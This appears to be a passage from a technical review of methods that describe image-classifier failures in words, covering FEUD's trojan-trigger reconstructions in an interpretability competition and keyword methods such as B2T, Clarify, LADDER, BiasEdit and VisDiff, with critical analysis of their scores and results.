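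| Trigger | Target class | FEUD's description | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face (patch) | bullfrog | yellow object with a face on it | 82% |
| Clownfish (patch) | albatross | picture of a clown fish in the water | 92% |
| Green star (patch) | orangutan | green star shaped object in the middle of a picture | 45% |
| Strawberry (patch) | goose | close up of a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it | 17% |
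| Jaguar (style) | vizsla, a dog breed | dog that is standing in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant skin (style) | ice cream | plate of food with a banana and a banana on it | 5% |
| Jellybeans (style) | ruler | dog that is sitting in a basket with a cake | 27% |
| Wood grain (style) | capuchin, a monkey | many birds that are sitting on a tree branch | 5% |
| Fork (natural) | cicada | fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork | 85% |
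| Apple (natural) | bucket | someone holding a blue and green object in their hands | 3% |
| Sandwich (natural) | cellphone | hamburger with lettuce and tomato on it | 88% |
| Donut (natural) | spoonbill | three donuts in a bag on a table | 76% |

Read literally, six of the descriptions identify the trigger: smiley face, clownfish, green star, fork, sandwich and donut. The description for the strawberry mentions only an unspecified fruit. None of the descriptions identifies the apple or any of the four styles, although one mentions a tree branch, which is loosely related to wood.

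Moore and Shriver didn't score the descriptions, but they bolded some words, apparently to mark matches with the trigger. They bolded "fruit" for the strawberry but nothing in the hamburger description. Their bolding gives a slightly different list of matches from the one above, and a stricter or looser judge could count one or two cases differently.

The survey tested FEUD's final pictures, not the descriptions on their own. The rules allowed captions, and *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* suggested captioned images. But only 45% of people identified the green star, which should have been easy for anyone who had read "green star shaped object", so most people probably relied on the pictures.

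The pictures and descriptions mostly succeeded or failed together. People were right 78% of the time on average for the six triggers that the descriptions name, but 12% of the time for the other six, which is no better than guessing. The average over all twelve triggers was 45%, which put FEUD in second place but did not beat the earlier record.

Some of FEUD's pictures led to fewer correct answers than random guessing would. If 100 people guessed at random, usually between 6% and 19% of them would be right. Only 5% were right with the pictures for elephant skin and wood grain, and 3% with those for the apple, so these pictures probably led people towards a particular wrong option.

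### The secret triggers

Moore and Shriver also guessed three of the four secret triggers: a spoon, a chair and a potted plant, which they called "plant". They guessed "basket" for the fourth, which was a carrot.

The carrot's target class was "drum". A basket is a round container and looks somewhat like a drum, so the pattern may have come to resemble the target class despite the penalty. An entry using a different method, SNAFUE, included the guesses "barrel" for the same trigger and "boxing gloves" for the potted plant, whose target was "punching bag". These guesses make sense if the searches found things that resemble the target or appear with it.

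*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that two entries found all four secret triggers. One, the main competition's winner, trains an image generator to make patches, and the other, TextCAVs, tests words directly on the classifier's features.

The three correct guesses count in favour of FEUD as a whole but are weak evidence of how much CLIP Interrogator helped. The rules let people guess by any means, and Moore and Shriver published their guesses for these triggers without descriptions. They could have recognised a spoon in the picture without any text.

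### Where the misses came from

A description can be wrong either because the pattern doesn't show the trigger or because CLIP Interrogator fails to recognise it when it does. Results from the 2023 survey help to separate these causes, because the nine earlier methods searched for the same triggers in the same network. One of those methods, the adversarial patch, is close to FEUD's first stage without the penalty.

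| Trigger | FEUD | Adversarial patch | Best of the nine earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 17% | 49% | 69% |
| Apple | 3% | 1% | 97% |
| Jaguar | 13% | 22% | 35% |
| Elephant skin | 5% | 3% | 43% |
| Jellybeans | 27% | 33% | 45% |
| Wood grain | 5% | 14% | 26% |

It was clearly possible to find the apple, since 96% and 97% of people identified it in pictures produced by two earlier methods. But almost nobody saw an apple in the adversarial patches, so FEUD's pattern probably didn't show a recognisable one either. FEUD therefore most likely missed the apple in its first stage.

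However, CLIP gave "apple" an average probability of 80% for those same adversarial patches, and below 30% for every other method. CLIP didn't favour "apple" for most methods, as it did "sandwich", so the patches may contain traces of an apple that CLIP can detect but people can't see. If FEUD's pattern has such traces too, comparing it with a short list of objects might have identified the apple that a free description missed.

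For the strawberry, the pattern must have contained something fruit-like, but the description left out the kind of fruit and added a bite. The third stage uses this description, so it may have redrawn the pattern as some other bitten fruit. That would explain why people did worse with FEUD's pictures than with plain adversarial patches, but it is only a guess, because the two methods' patterns also differ. Running the third stage again with the word "strawberry", or with no text, could test it.

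FEUD probably went wrong on the styles in its first stage. A style covers the whole image, while FEUD searches for a small square, and Reese and colleagues confirm that its developers designed it mainly for patches. Three of the four descriptions also seem closer to the target class than to the trigger. The jaguar style's target is a dog breed, and the description mentions a dog. The elephant skin style's target is ice cream, and the description mentions food with bananas, which could come from a banana split. The wood grain style's target is a monkey, and monkeys sit on branches. The fourth description, a dog in a basket with a cake, fits neither the jellybeans style nor its target, a ruler.

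Even a perfect pattern might not have helped with styles, because captioners tend to name objects and leave out textures. Casper and colleagues saw this in a small experiment with real photographs that SNAFUE had selected for their effect on a classifier. BLIP captioned each photograph in a set of ten, and ChatGPT summarised what the captions had in common. The method worked for sets of cats and children. For sets of red cars and of black and white objects, it named the objects but missed some of the important features. For pictures with stripes and bars, ChatGPT found no common theme. The researchers concluded that a person was clearly better at this task.

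Running CLIP Interrogator on the true trigger, such as a picture in the elephant-skin style, would show which stage is responsible for the failure. If the output mentions elephant skin or wrinkles, the problem is the recovered pattern. If it describes something else, a better pattern wouldn't have been enough.

### Captions or CLIP keywords?

Both the competition report and the TrojAI report say that FEUD uses a CLIP model to generate the descriptions, but CLIP can't generate text by itself. CLIP Interrogator usually produces a caption followed by fragments such as "digital art", whereas FEUD's twelve published descriptions are all single sentences that read like captions from BLIP or a similar model.

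Moore and Shriver list the `clip_interrogator` package among the code's requirements, which fits their account of the second stage. But the package can produce both captions and keywords, so the listing doesn't show whether FEUD used the keywords. They also write that the third stage receives the "best prompt". They may have included keywords in this prompt and published only the caption.

The published table is therefore evidence only about a captioner. It doesn't show whether CLIP's phrases would have added "strawberry" to the caption about fruit, or "wood texture" to the one about birds on a branch. This is worth testing, because CLIP Interrogator's lists contain many words for styles and materials, which captions tend to lack. A test could use CLIP to rank a few hundred textures and objects for each of the twelve patterns and check how high the true trigger ranks.

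### Fluent sentences can hide a failed search

All twelve descriptions are equally fluent, so an analyst can't tell from the wording that "a dog that is standing in the grass with a toy" is wrong and "three donuts in a bag on a table" is right. The patterns may give more warning. If the first stage produces a coloured smear, the analyst can see that the search found nothing clear, but the caption still describes a definite scene.

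The third stage can make this worse by drawing the scene. Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, Moore describes the conversion into something a human analyst would recognise as FEUD's "real magic". It is useful when the pattern shows the trigger. When it doesn't, the result is a realistic picture of the wrong thing. (In the same interview, Shriver calls the work "still very experimental".)

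Another entry, Prototype Generation, took the opposite approach. It put few constraints on the picture, because strong constraints can produce details that look sensible but don't reflect what the network learned. Using few constraints makes the pictures harder to recognise, and the entry came fourth.

The wrong descriptions would mislead an analyst in different ways. For the class "vizsla", a dog in the grass sounds like what a healthy classifier should have learned, so the analyst would probably conclude there was no trojan. For the class "ruler", a dog in a basket with a cake sounds like a strange planted trigger, so the analyst might spend days testing images of dogs and cakes.

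The problem is worse if nobody knows which classes to examine. FEUD needs a target class as input, so checking a whole ImageNet classifier means running it 1,000 times, once per class. This network has 16 trojans, each with its own target class. If FEUD identified half of the triggers, as it did in the table, only about eight of the 1,000 descriptions would identify a trigger, and the rest would be just as fluent.

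Running the same search on an intact ResNet-50 is a better test of a recovered pattern than checking that it causes the target label. The search optimised the pattern to cause that label, and a pattern can do so without resembling the trigger. If the intact network also yields a dog in the grass for "vizsla", the description reflects the normal class and not the trojan. A difference between the networks doesn't prove there is a trojan, because two searches can give different patterns by chance, so the comparison needs several runs on each network.

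Even a description that differs between the networks may name something that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from the training data, such as grass for cows. Similarly, bananas might raise a classifier's score for "ice cream" because it was trained on photographs of banana splits. A description that mentions bananas would then be accurate, but it would count as a miss in the table, which only covers the planted trigger. To check, one would have to add bananas to ordinary photographs and measure the change in the ice cream score.

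The later paper *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) also reconstructs triggers with a diffusion model, but it evaluates them without words, by testing whether they can distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. On one standard benchmark, the method was up to 7.1% more accurate than the alternatives. It can reveal that a network is sabotaged even if nobody can name the trigger, but someone who wants to know which objects to keep away from the camera would still need a description.

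## Keywords drawn from a classifier's mistakes

Most faults in real classifiers are accidental, so there is usually no list of triggers to search for. Anyone with labelled photographs can see which ones a classifier gets wrong, and those photographs may have something visible in common. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bias-to-Text (B2T), a method for describing what they share in words. B2T captions the misclassified photographs of a class and looks for words that fit them better than they fit the correctly classified ones.

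The classifier affects the keywords only through the sorting, as in the first section's example of sorting photographs by whether the classifier classifies them correctly.

### From mistakes to keywords

B2T splits the labelled photographs of one class into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. A captioner, by default a fast one called ClipCap, writes a sentence about each misclassified photograph. YAKE, a program that picks out characteristic words and phrases from a text, then extracts up to 20 keywords of at most three words each from the captions.

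Some of these keywords, such as "bird", will fit the correctly classified pictures just as well. To remove them, CLIP compares each keyword $a$ with both sets. The B2T score is the difference between the two average similarities:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{wrong}}} \cos(x,a) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{correct}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{correct}}} \cos(x,a)$$

A difference between two average cosines can't exceed 2, but the published scores go up to 7.01. The researchers probably multiplied the cosines by 100, in which case a score of 2.85 means a difference of 0.0285.

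For example, the imagined classifier from the first section, which relies on snow, labels 90 of 100 husky photographs correctly. It misses the ten without snow, which show huskies on beaches, lawns and sofas. The similarities below are invented.

| Keyword | Mean similarity, 10 wrong | Mean similarity, 90 correct | B2T score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 0.221 | 0.190 | 3.1 |
| lawn | 0.213 | 0.199 | 1.4 |
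| husky | 0.271 | 0.273 | −0.2 |
| snow | 0.188 | 0.236 | −4.8 |

B2T would report "beach" and perhaps "lawn". It would never score "snow", because no caption of a misclassified picture contains the word. A keyword describes what the misclassified pictures have in common, which is often the opposite of what the classifier relies on, as Kim and colleagues note in a footnote. Their keyword for the "blond" class of a hair-colour classifier is "man", because the classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women.

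It is easy to infer "woman" from the keyword "man", but harder to infer "snow" from "beach", "lawn" and "sofa". The pictures behind those three keywords have only the lack of snow in common, and captions rarely mention what is missing.

The method runs quickly. On a single graphics card, captioning the 19,867 validation pictures of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, took about 30 minutes, and computing the scores took 33 seconds.

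### What the keywords revealed

In Waterbirds, the background predicts the kind of bird, and B2T found this known problem. For misclassified waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bamboo" 2.85, while "bird" scored −0.09. "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's labels, which only distinguish land from water. For landbirds, the high-scoring keywords included "seagull" (3.10) and "beach" (2.45).

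The next table comes from the paper's full keyword lists, whose scores differ slightly from those in its main text. It compares the classifier's accuracy on pictures whose captions contain each keyword with its accuracy on the whole class.

| Pictures | Class | Keyword | B2T score | Accuracy with keyword | Accuracy on class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond | man | 1.22 | 38.2% | 86.0% |
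| Waterbirds | waterbird | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% | 75.6% |
| Waterbirds | landbird | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% | 89.9% |
| Dollar Street | wardrobe | cave | 1.83 | 0.0% | 60.7% |
| Dollar Street | stove | fire | 0.80 | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet | ant | flower | 1.03 | 20.9% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | stethoscope | baby | 1.23 | 24.4% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet | horizontal bar | swings | 7.01 | 6.3% | 70.8% |

Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from homes with very different incomes. An ImageNet classifier recognised the wardrobes of richer households and often missed those of poorer ones. One wardrobe it missed was in a Tanzanian home with an income of $32 a month. The classifier labelled it "poncho", and the caption was "the cave is full of surprises".

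The captioner mistook a dark room for a cave, so the keyword is wrong as a description, but it does lead to a real group of failures. Looking for pictures of wardrobes in caves would therefore teach a reader nothing. The lists also omit the number of pictures behind each accuracy figure, so an accuracy of 0.0% could come from a single photograph.

B2T also works for pictures that differ from the training data as a whole. On ImageNet pictures with artificial snowfall, the keyword "snow falling" scored 3.05, and accuracy on the pictures with that keyword was 27.9%, compared with 64.6% overall. On pictures with artificial frost, one keyword was "window", presumably because they look like photos taken through a frozen pane.

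### When the classifier is CLIP

The ImageNet findings about ants, stethoscopes and horizontal bars describe CLIP itself, not a network trained on ImageNet. In that part of the study, CLIP classified images by choosing among the 1,000 class names, with an accuracy of about 61%. It often mistook ants on flowers for bees, so the keyword "flower" describes an association that CLIP learned from web pictures and their texts.

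A second CLIP model scored the keywords, and ClipCap writes its captions from CLIP embeddings, so the classifier, captioner and scorer may all make the same mistake. If CLIP takes an ant on a flower for a bee, the captioner may also write "a bee on a flower". "Bee" was one of the keywords for the ant class, with a score of 0.99. Some of the pictures may really show bees, or the captioner may have made the same mistake as the classifier.

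This matters for finding wrong labels, another use that Kim and colleagues propose. They show a photograph labelled "fly" that the classifier called "bee" and the captioner described as "a bee on a yellow flower", and they conclude that the label is wrong. They may be right, but the classifier and the captioner aren't independent sources of evidence, so someone who knows insects should decide.

A problem can also stay completely hidden if CLIP's embeddings barely encode the relevant detail, because the captions won't include it and the score won't reflect it. This is less of a concern for the hair-colour, bird and Dollar Street classifiers, which were ordinary ResNet-50 networks.

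### Does a higher score mean a worse failure?

To validate the score, Kim and colleagues compared it with what they call subgroup accuracy. Across the keywords for the waterbird class, the correlation was −0.95, which they take as evidence that a higher score means a stronger bias.

However, their subgroup accuracy also comes from CLIP similarity. For each keyword, they ranked the pictures by similarity to it and computed the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly classified picture is more similar to the keyword than a randomly chosen misclassified one. "Bamboo" had an AUROC of 0.29, below the 0.5 of a keyword that fits both sets equally well.

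The B2T score and the AUROC compare the same two lists of numbers in different ways. Three invented keywords show how closely the two measures rise and fall together. The similarities are multiplied by 100. Each set has three pictures, so there are nine pairs.

| Keyword | Misclassified pictures | Correct pictures | B2T score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 22, 20 | 21, 19, 17 | 3 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
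| B | 22, 20, 18 | 21, 19, 17 | 1 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| C | 21, 19, 17 | 22, 20, 18 | −1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.99, even though the numbers don't come from any images. If the similarities were random draws from a normal distribution with the same spread for every keyword, the expected correlation in large samples would be $-\sqrt{3/\pi}$, or about −0.98. So the reported −0.95 is almost no evidence about whether the score measures bias.

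The full keyword lists allow a better test, because a keyword's accuracy there depends on which captions contain it, not on CLIP similarity. Across the 20 keywords in each list, the correlation between score and accuracy is −0.57 for landbirds, −0.48 for blond hair and −0.06 for waterbirds. Two of the waterbird keywords, "area" and "great bird", have 0% accuracy, probably because very few captions contain them. Without these two, the waterbird correlation is −0.40.

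So the score seems to indicate how badly the classifier does, but only roughly. "Forest" scores higher than "branch" (2.12 against 1.20), yet the classifier is much less accurate on pictures with "branch" (35.7% against 61.5%). For blond hair, "player" scores only 0.42, but the classifier's accuracy on those pictures is 27.8%, even lower than for "man".

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the sign of a keyword's score matters in use. They added keywords to the prompts of a CLIP classifier, so that "a photo of a landbird" became "a photo of a landbird in the forest", and averaged over the keywords. They then measured worst-group accuracy, which on Waterbirds is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background. Keywords with positive scores raised it from 50.3% to 61.7%, while keywords with negative scores lowered it to 45.4%. On CelebA, positive keywords raised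 it from 76.2% to 80.0%, and negative ones lowered it to 72.9%. CLIP again both scores the keywords and classifies the images, but accuracy is measured against the datasets' own labels.

### Retraining with the keywords

If the keywords identify real weaknesses, they should help to repair the classifier. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to sort the training pictures into groups, with prompts such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", using keywords that had scored above 1.0. They then retrained the classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss $L_g$ of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

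$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. Ordinary training minimises the average loss instead, so the loss can stay high on a small group such as blond men.

| Training | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| JTT (gives more weight to early mistakes) | 81.5% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.3% |
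| DRO, groups from B2T keywords | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| DRO, true groups | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |

The keywords worked as well as the true group labels. The small lead over them is within the variation between training runs.

This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, since the test uses the true groups and doesn't involve CLIP. But somebody had to recognise that "forest" and "woods" belong together as land, and "ocean" and "lake" as water, which is easy in a dataset known for this problem. The researchers also chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, which normally requires some true group labels.

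Bad keywords also do little harm to retraining. When Kim and colleagues added the irrelevant keyword "face" to "man", worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell only from 90.4% to 90.0%. They explain that a meaningless keyword produces a roughly random group, which is harmless. So successful retraining doesn't show that every keyword on the list is meaningful.

The gains were smaller in a harder test with cats and dogs. The keywords were "street" and "parked" for misclassified cats and "room" and "sleeping" for misclassified dogs. In the most biased version, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5% to 51.6%, close to the 52.6% with true groups. With ten classes instead of two, it rose only from 63.2% to 65.2%, though the true groups gave just 66.3%.

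Kim and colleagues also compared the groups directly with the true labels. B2T identified blond men and waterbirds on land almost perfectly, far better than three earlier methods that infer the groups from the classifier's errors. This comparison doesn't use the B2T score either. But the earlier methods had no keywords to work with, while B2T had the word "man" and only needed CLIP to recognise men in photographs, which CLIP does well.

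Retraining the classifier with DRO changed B2T's results on the same photographs. "Man" disappeared from the keywords for blond hair. For landbirds, the score for "seagull" fell from 3.10 to 1.85, and the score for "beach" fell from 2.45 to 1.15.

### Other captioners and scoring models

The main keywords don't depend on the choice of captioner. Kim and colleagues tried ClipCap, BLIP, CoCa, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, and all five led to "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach". ClipCap was the only one that produced "rainforest" and "lake" and the only one that missed "boat". Replacing YAKE with a simple word count made little difference.

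The choice of scoring model matters more than it first appears to. Four models ranked the keywords for blond hair in the same order:

| Scoring model | "man" | "player" | "face" | "actress" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.06 | 0.35 | −0.28 | −1.63 |
| OpenCLIP | 2.23 | 1.30 | 0.44 | −2.48 |
| BLIP | 1.19 | 0.74 | 0.49 | −1.68 |
| BLIP-2 | 4.04 | 2.67 | 1.46 | −4.25 |

But the models' scores differ in scale, and some differ in sign. With the threshold of 1.0 that the researchers used for CLIP, OpenCLIP would also keep "player", and BLIP-2 would keep "face" as well. Changing the scoring model therefore requires a new threshold.

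B2T is also weak on medical and satellite images, as general captioners are. ClipCap gave chest X-rays captions such as "broken nose" and satellite images trivial captions such as "city from the air".

### Keywords compared with people's descriptions

In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) had people find the feature that a classifier's mistakes share. Their interface shows correctly classified and misclassified pictures of a class side by side, and the user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it". CLIP then splits the pictures by similarity to the phrase, and the user sees a score from 0 to 1 for how well the phrase separates the errors from the rest.

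In one study, 26 people who needed no knowledge of machine learning spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. On CelebA, many wrote "men", as B2T had. Some also noticed that the classifier missed people with darker or bleached blond hair. B2T's 20 keywords for the class include no shade of blond, but the two studies used different classifiers.

For the comparison with B2T, one of the researchers used the interface on ImageNet and found 31 classes with a feature that seemed to mislead the classifier. The table shows B2T's top keyword for five of these classes and the number of pictures that contain it.

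| Class | Top B2T keyword | B2T score | Pictures | Accuracy on them | Human phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spotlight | street lamp | 3.32 | 1 | 0.0% | shining |
| rifle | person | 1.59 | 14 | 14.3% | wooden barrel |
| bighorn | goat | 1.39 | 17 | 5.9% | rocky hillside |
| academic gown | person | 0.51 | 24 | 25.0% | many people in robes |
| loupe | black | 0.01 | 4 | 0.0% | person holding a magnifying glass |

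"Street lamp" appears in the caption of only one picture. Its accuracy has to be 0%, because B2T takes keywords only from the captions of misclassified pictures. Its score is based on more evidence, since it averages over all the pictures in the class. "Lamp", "street" and "city" also scored highly for spotlights, so the classifier may have trouble with street scenes, but one caption is a weak reason to single out street lamps.

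"Goat" has the opposite problem. It appears in the captions of 17 pictures, but a bighorn is a wild sheep, and a captioner that hasn't learned the word "bighorn" may well call it a goat. In that case, the keyword suggests that some bighorns look like goats but gives no information about the background.

Lee and colleagues then tested how well each method's phrases pick out difficult pictures. They split each class in two, using either B2T's top keyword or the human phrase, and measured accuracy on the harder part. Accuracy was 45.2% with B2T's keywords and 21.1% with the human phrases, so the human phrases picked out harder pictures. Retraining with the human phrases raised accuracy on the hard pictures from 21.1% to 28.7%, while retraining with B2T's keywords lowered it slightly, from 45.2% to 44.3%. The human phrase was never B2T's top keyword, and it was among the top ten for only 5 of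 the 31 classes.

The conditions favoured the people. The 31 classes were ones where one of the system's developers had already found a describable problem. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 pictures per class, which leaves few mistakes to caption, whereas Kim and colleagues had used the much larger training set. The interface also suggested keywords taken from captions, an idea that Lee and colleagues credit to B2T, so the people had some help with their phrases.

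Even so, the result fits the weak correlations above. A person can use B2T's list as a set of suggestions, as Lee and colleagues recommend, but the top keyword is not reliable enough to use without looking at the pictures. Kim and colleagues also leave the final judgement to the user.

### Naming the feature instead of its opposite

Several later methods try to name the feature that the classifier relies on. *Say My Name* (Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) does this by choosing different pictures to caption. For the class "waterbird", it captions pictures of waterbirds that the classifier gets right and of landbirds that it wrongly calls waterbirds. The birds differ, so what the two sets share is more likely to be the water.

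They turn the captions into embeddings with a text encoder and compute an average $E(c)$ for each class $c$, giving the correct and the wrong pictures equal weight. Subtracting the average over all $C$ classes removes whatever is common to the whole dataset:

$$E^*(c) = E(c) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} E(i)$$

The method ranks keywords by their similarity to $E^*(c)$. For the snow classifier, it would combine huskies in snow with, for example, wolves in snow that the classifier called huskies, and "snow" would rank near the top. This requires data that contains pictures the classifier wrongly assigns to the class. A minimum keyword frequency also removes words that appear in only one caption.

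*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two sets of pictures as B2T but reverses the comparison, looking for sentences that describe what the correctly classified pictures have and the misclassified ones lack. For waterbirds, these include "a seagul sitting on a dock with boats in the background" (the captioner's spelling). GPT-4o uses the sentences, without the pictures, to propose features to test. To compare the two sets, *LADDER* uses the classifier's own features, translated into CLIP's space by a method described in a later section.

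They check each proposed feature by comparing the classifier's accuracy on images with and without it. In chest X-rays, the classifier recognised a collapsed lung in about 98% of patients who already had a chest tube, the usual treatment, but in only 31% of those without one. They could work with X-rays because they used radiologists' reports instead of general captions, and a CLIP model trained on X-rays.

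Retraining with LADDER's features gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. B2T's figures from a separate experiment were 90.7% and 90.4%, so neither method is clearly better on these two datasets. Better captions, from GPT-4o instead of BLIP, raised LADDER's accuracy to 93.1% and 90.3%.

*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) finds the same information by counting words in BLIP-2 captions of generated pictures. The image generator exaggerates whatever is typical of each class in the training data, so the most frequent words indicate the bias.

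### Tagging every picture first

Another change is to describe all the pictures before looking at the mistakes, as *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) does. A multimodal language model proposes attributes, such as the background or whether something hides part of the object, and then tags every picture for each one. The program searches combinations of tags for groups with low accuracy. It ignores groups with fewer than ten pictures, a rule that would have excluded "street lamp".

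Because every picture has a tag for every attribute, correctly classified pictures count as much as misclassified ones, and a group's accuracy doesn't depend on whether a caption mentioned the attribute. The search can also find combinations that no single keyword expresses, such as a dark object on a dark background. But as it searches more combinations, more groups will have low accuracy by chance.

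*GH-ESD* (2025), from Apple, adds a statistical test for each proposed group. It also extends the approach to object detectors, where a failure may involve one object rather than the whole image. VisDiff, covered in the next section, instead gives a language model the captions of two sets of images and asks it how they differ.

### Looking for the bias in the data alone

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, stop using the classifier's mistakes. A vision-language model tags the training pictures, and for each class the method picks the tag that tells us most about whether a picture belongs to it. With $Z_c$ for membership of class $c$, $W_a$ for the presence of tag $a$ and $H$ for entropy, the measure of uncertainty in information theory, this is the mutual information:

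$$MI(Z_c; W_a) = H(Z_c) - H(Z_c \mid W_a)$$

The tag must also make the class more likely. Mutual information deals well with rare words. In the earlier table of invented counts for huskies and other dogs, "snow" has a mutual information of 0.13 bits, "sled race" 0.03 and "aurora borealis" 0.003, even though the last two had more extreme ratios.

Seo and colleagues compared the results with B2T's on portraits labelled "young" or "old", where nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. They varied the share of exceptions, such as young men. The table gives the top keyword for each label.

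| Share of exceptions | B2T | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | glasses / jugglings | woman / man |
| 1% | man / hat | woman / man |
| 5% | man / woman | woman / man |

B2T finds the problem at 5%, though its keywords name the opposite, as usual, but it fails at 0%. If the pictures it examines contain no young men either, the classifier can't misclassify any, and the few remaining mistakes have other causes. On Waterbirds, the other method found "forest" and "water" at every level, while B2T's top keywords changed each time, from "flies" and "pond" to "water" and "woods" and then "beach" and "pond".

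Seo and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage. It is one for finding patterns in a dataset, and the patterns were useful: by editing the training pictures to break them up, the researchers raised accuracy on exceptional birds from 21.7% to 58.3% in the version with no exceptions. (They didn't include B2T in the retraining comparison.)

But the method never uses the classifier, so it would also report "woman" and "man" for one that had learned to judge age perfectly. B2T's keywords change with the share of exceptions partly because the classifier's behaviour changes. The tags list features that a classifier could have learned from the data, and the mistakes help to show which of them it did learn, if the test pictures include enough exceptions.

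*CB-SLICE* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that explanations of mistakes from a separate model such as CLIP have no connection to how the classifier reached its decision. For example, B2T's keyword "man" describes which blond people the classifier gets wrong, but the cause could be short hair, a beard or a darker shade of blond, all of which are more common among the men. *CB-SLICE* instead looks for groups of errors inside classifiers that pass every decision through a layer of named concepts. This ties the words to the decision, but it only works for classifiers built this way.

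## Describing how two sets of images differ

B2T takes its keywords only from captions of misclassified photographs, and uses the correctly classified ones just for scoring. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced VisDiff, which takes any two sets of images, A and B, and looks for phrases that are true more often of A than of B. A language model suggests these phrases after reading captions from both sets. The sets can be the images a classifier got wrong and those it got right, two datasets, or the outputs of two image generators.

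### Proposing and ranking

VisDiff draws 20 random images from each set and captions them with BLIP-2. GPT-4 uses both lists of captions to propose ten concepts that are more likely to be true of set A. Three rounds, each with a new sample, produce 30 concepts. CLIP compares every concept with every image in both sets, and VisDiff ranks the concepts by how well they separate the sets.

In one published example, A shows people riding racehorses and B shows people riding dressage horses. The captions for A include "a group of jockeys and horses are racing on a green field" and one about a cowboy at a rodeo. Those for B include "a person is riding a black horse in an arena". VisDiff's output was "horse racing events". The ranking matters because "rodeo" would also fit the sample from A, but probably few of the other images in A.

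The ranking statistic is the AUROC, which Kim and colleagues used to check their B2T scores. Here it is the share of pairs in which the image from A matches the phrase $y$ better than the image from B:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(y) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(a,y) > \cos(b,y)\right]$$

A phrase that separates the sets perfectly gets a score of 1. VisDiff also uses a t-test to drop proposals whose similarities don't differ significantly between the sets at the 5% level.

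The AUROC is easier to interpret for a feature that an image either has or lacks. Suppose CLIP detects the feature perfectly, and the feature appears in a share $p_A$ of set A and $p_B$ of set B. Counting ties as half, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

A feature in 60% of A and 20% of B would therefore score 0.70.

GPT-4's proposals need checking because it is given only 40 captions at a time and no images. If 20% of the images in both sets show a collar, the number of collars in the two samples will still differ by four or more in about one round out of six. The captions can also be wrong, and GPT-4 sometimes describes the captions instead of the images, as in "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption". CLIP compares each phrase with all the images. But it can only rank what GPT-4 proposed, so a difference that no caption mentions will usually be missed.

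### How often VisDiff finds a known difference

To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two sentences, such as "SUVs on a road" and "Sedans on a road", and the researchers collected the top 100 Bing images for each sentence. These 150 pairs are split equally into easy, medium and hard. The other 37 compare ordinary ImageNet pictures with variants such as sketches or scenes at dusk.

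GPT-4 also graded the answers, giving 1 for a match with the known difference, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise. On a sample of 200 proposals, its grades correlated at 0.80 with the average grade from four people. The table gives top-1 accuracy, which is the average grade of the highest-ranked phrase, and top-5 accuracy, which uses the best grade among the first five.

| Source of proposals | Ranked by | Easy | Medium | Hard |
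|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 captions read by GPT-4 (VisDiff) | CLIP | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.80 |
| Grid of 40 images shown to GPT-4V | CLIP | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.87 | 0.57 / 0.74 |
| Grid of 40 images shown to LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.39 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.43 |
| BLIP-2 captions read by GPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5, looking at each image | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.38 / 0.62 |
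| BLIP-2 captions read by GPT-4 | Vicuna-1.5, reading each caption | 0.60 / 0.92 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.61 |
| BLIP-2 captions read by GPT-4 | no ranking | not reported | not reported | 0.54 / 0.68 |

Leaving out captions hurt performance only slightly when the model was GPT-4V. It did better on easy pairs but slightly worse on hard ones, probably because fitting 40 images into one grid loses detail.

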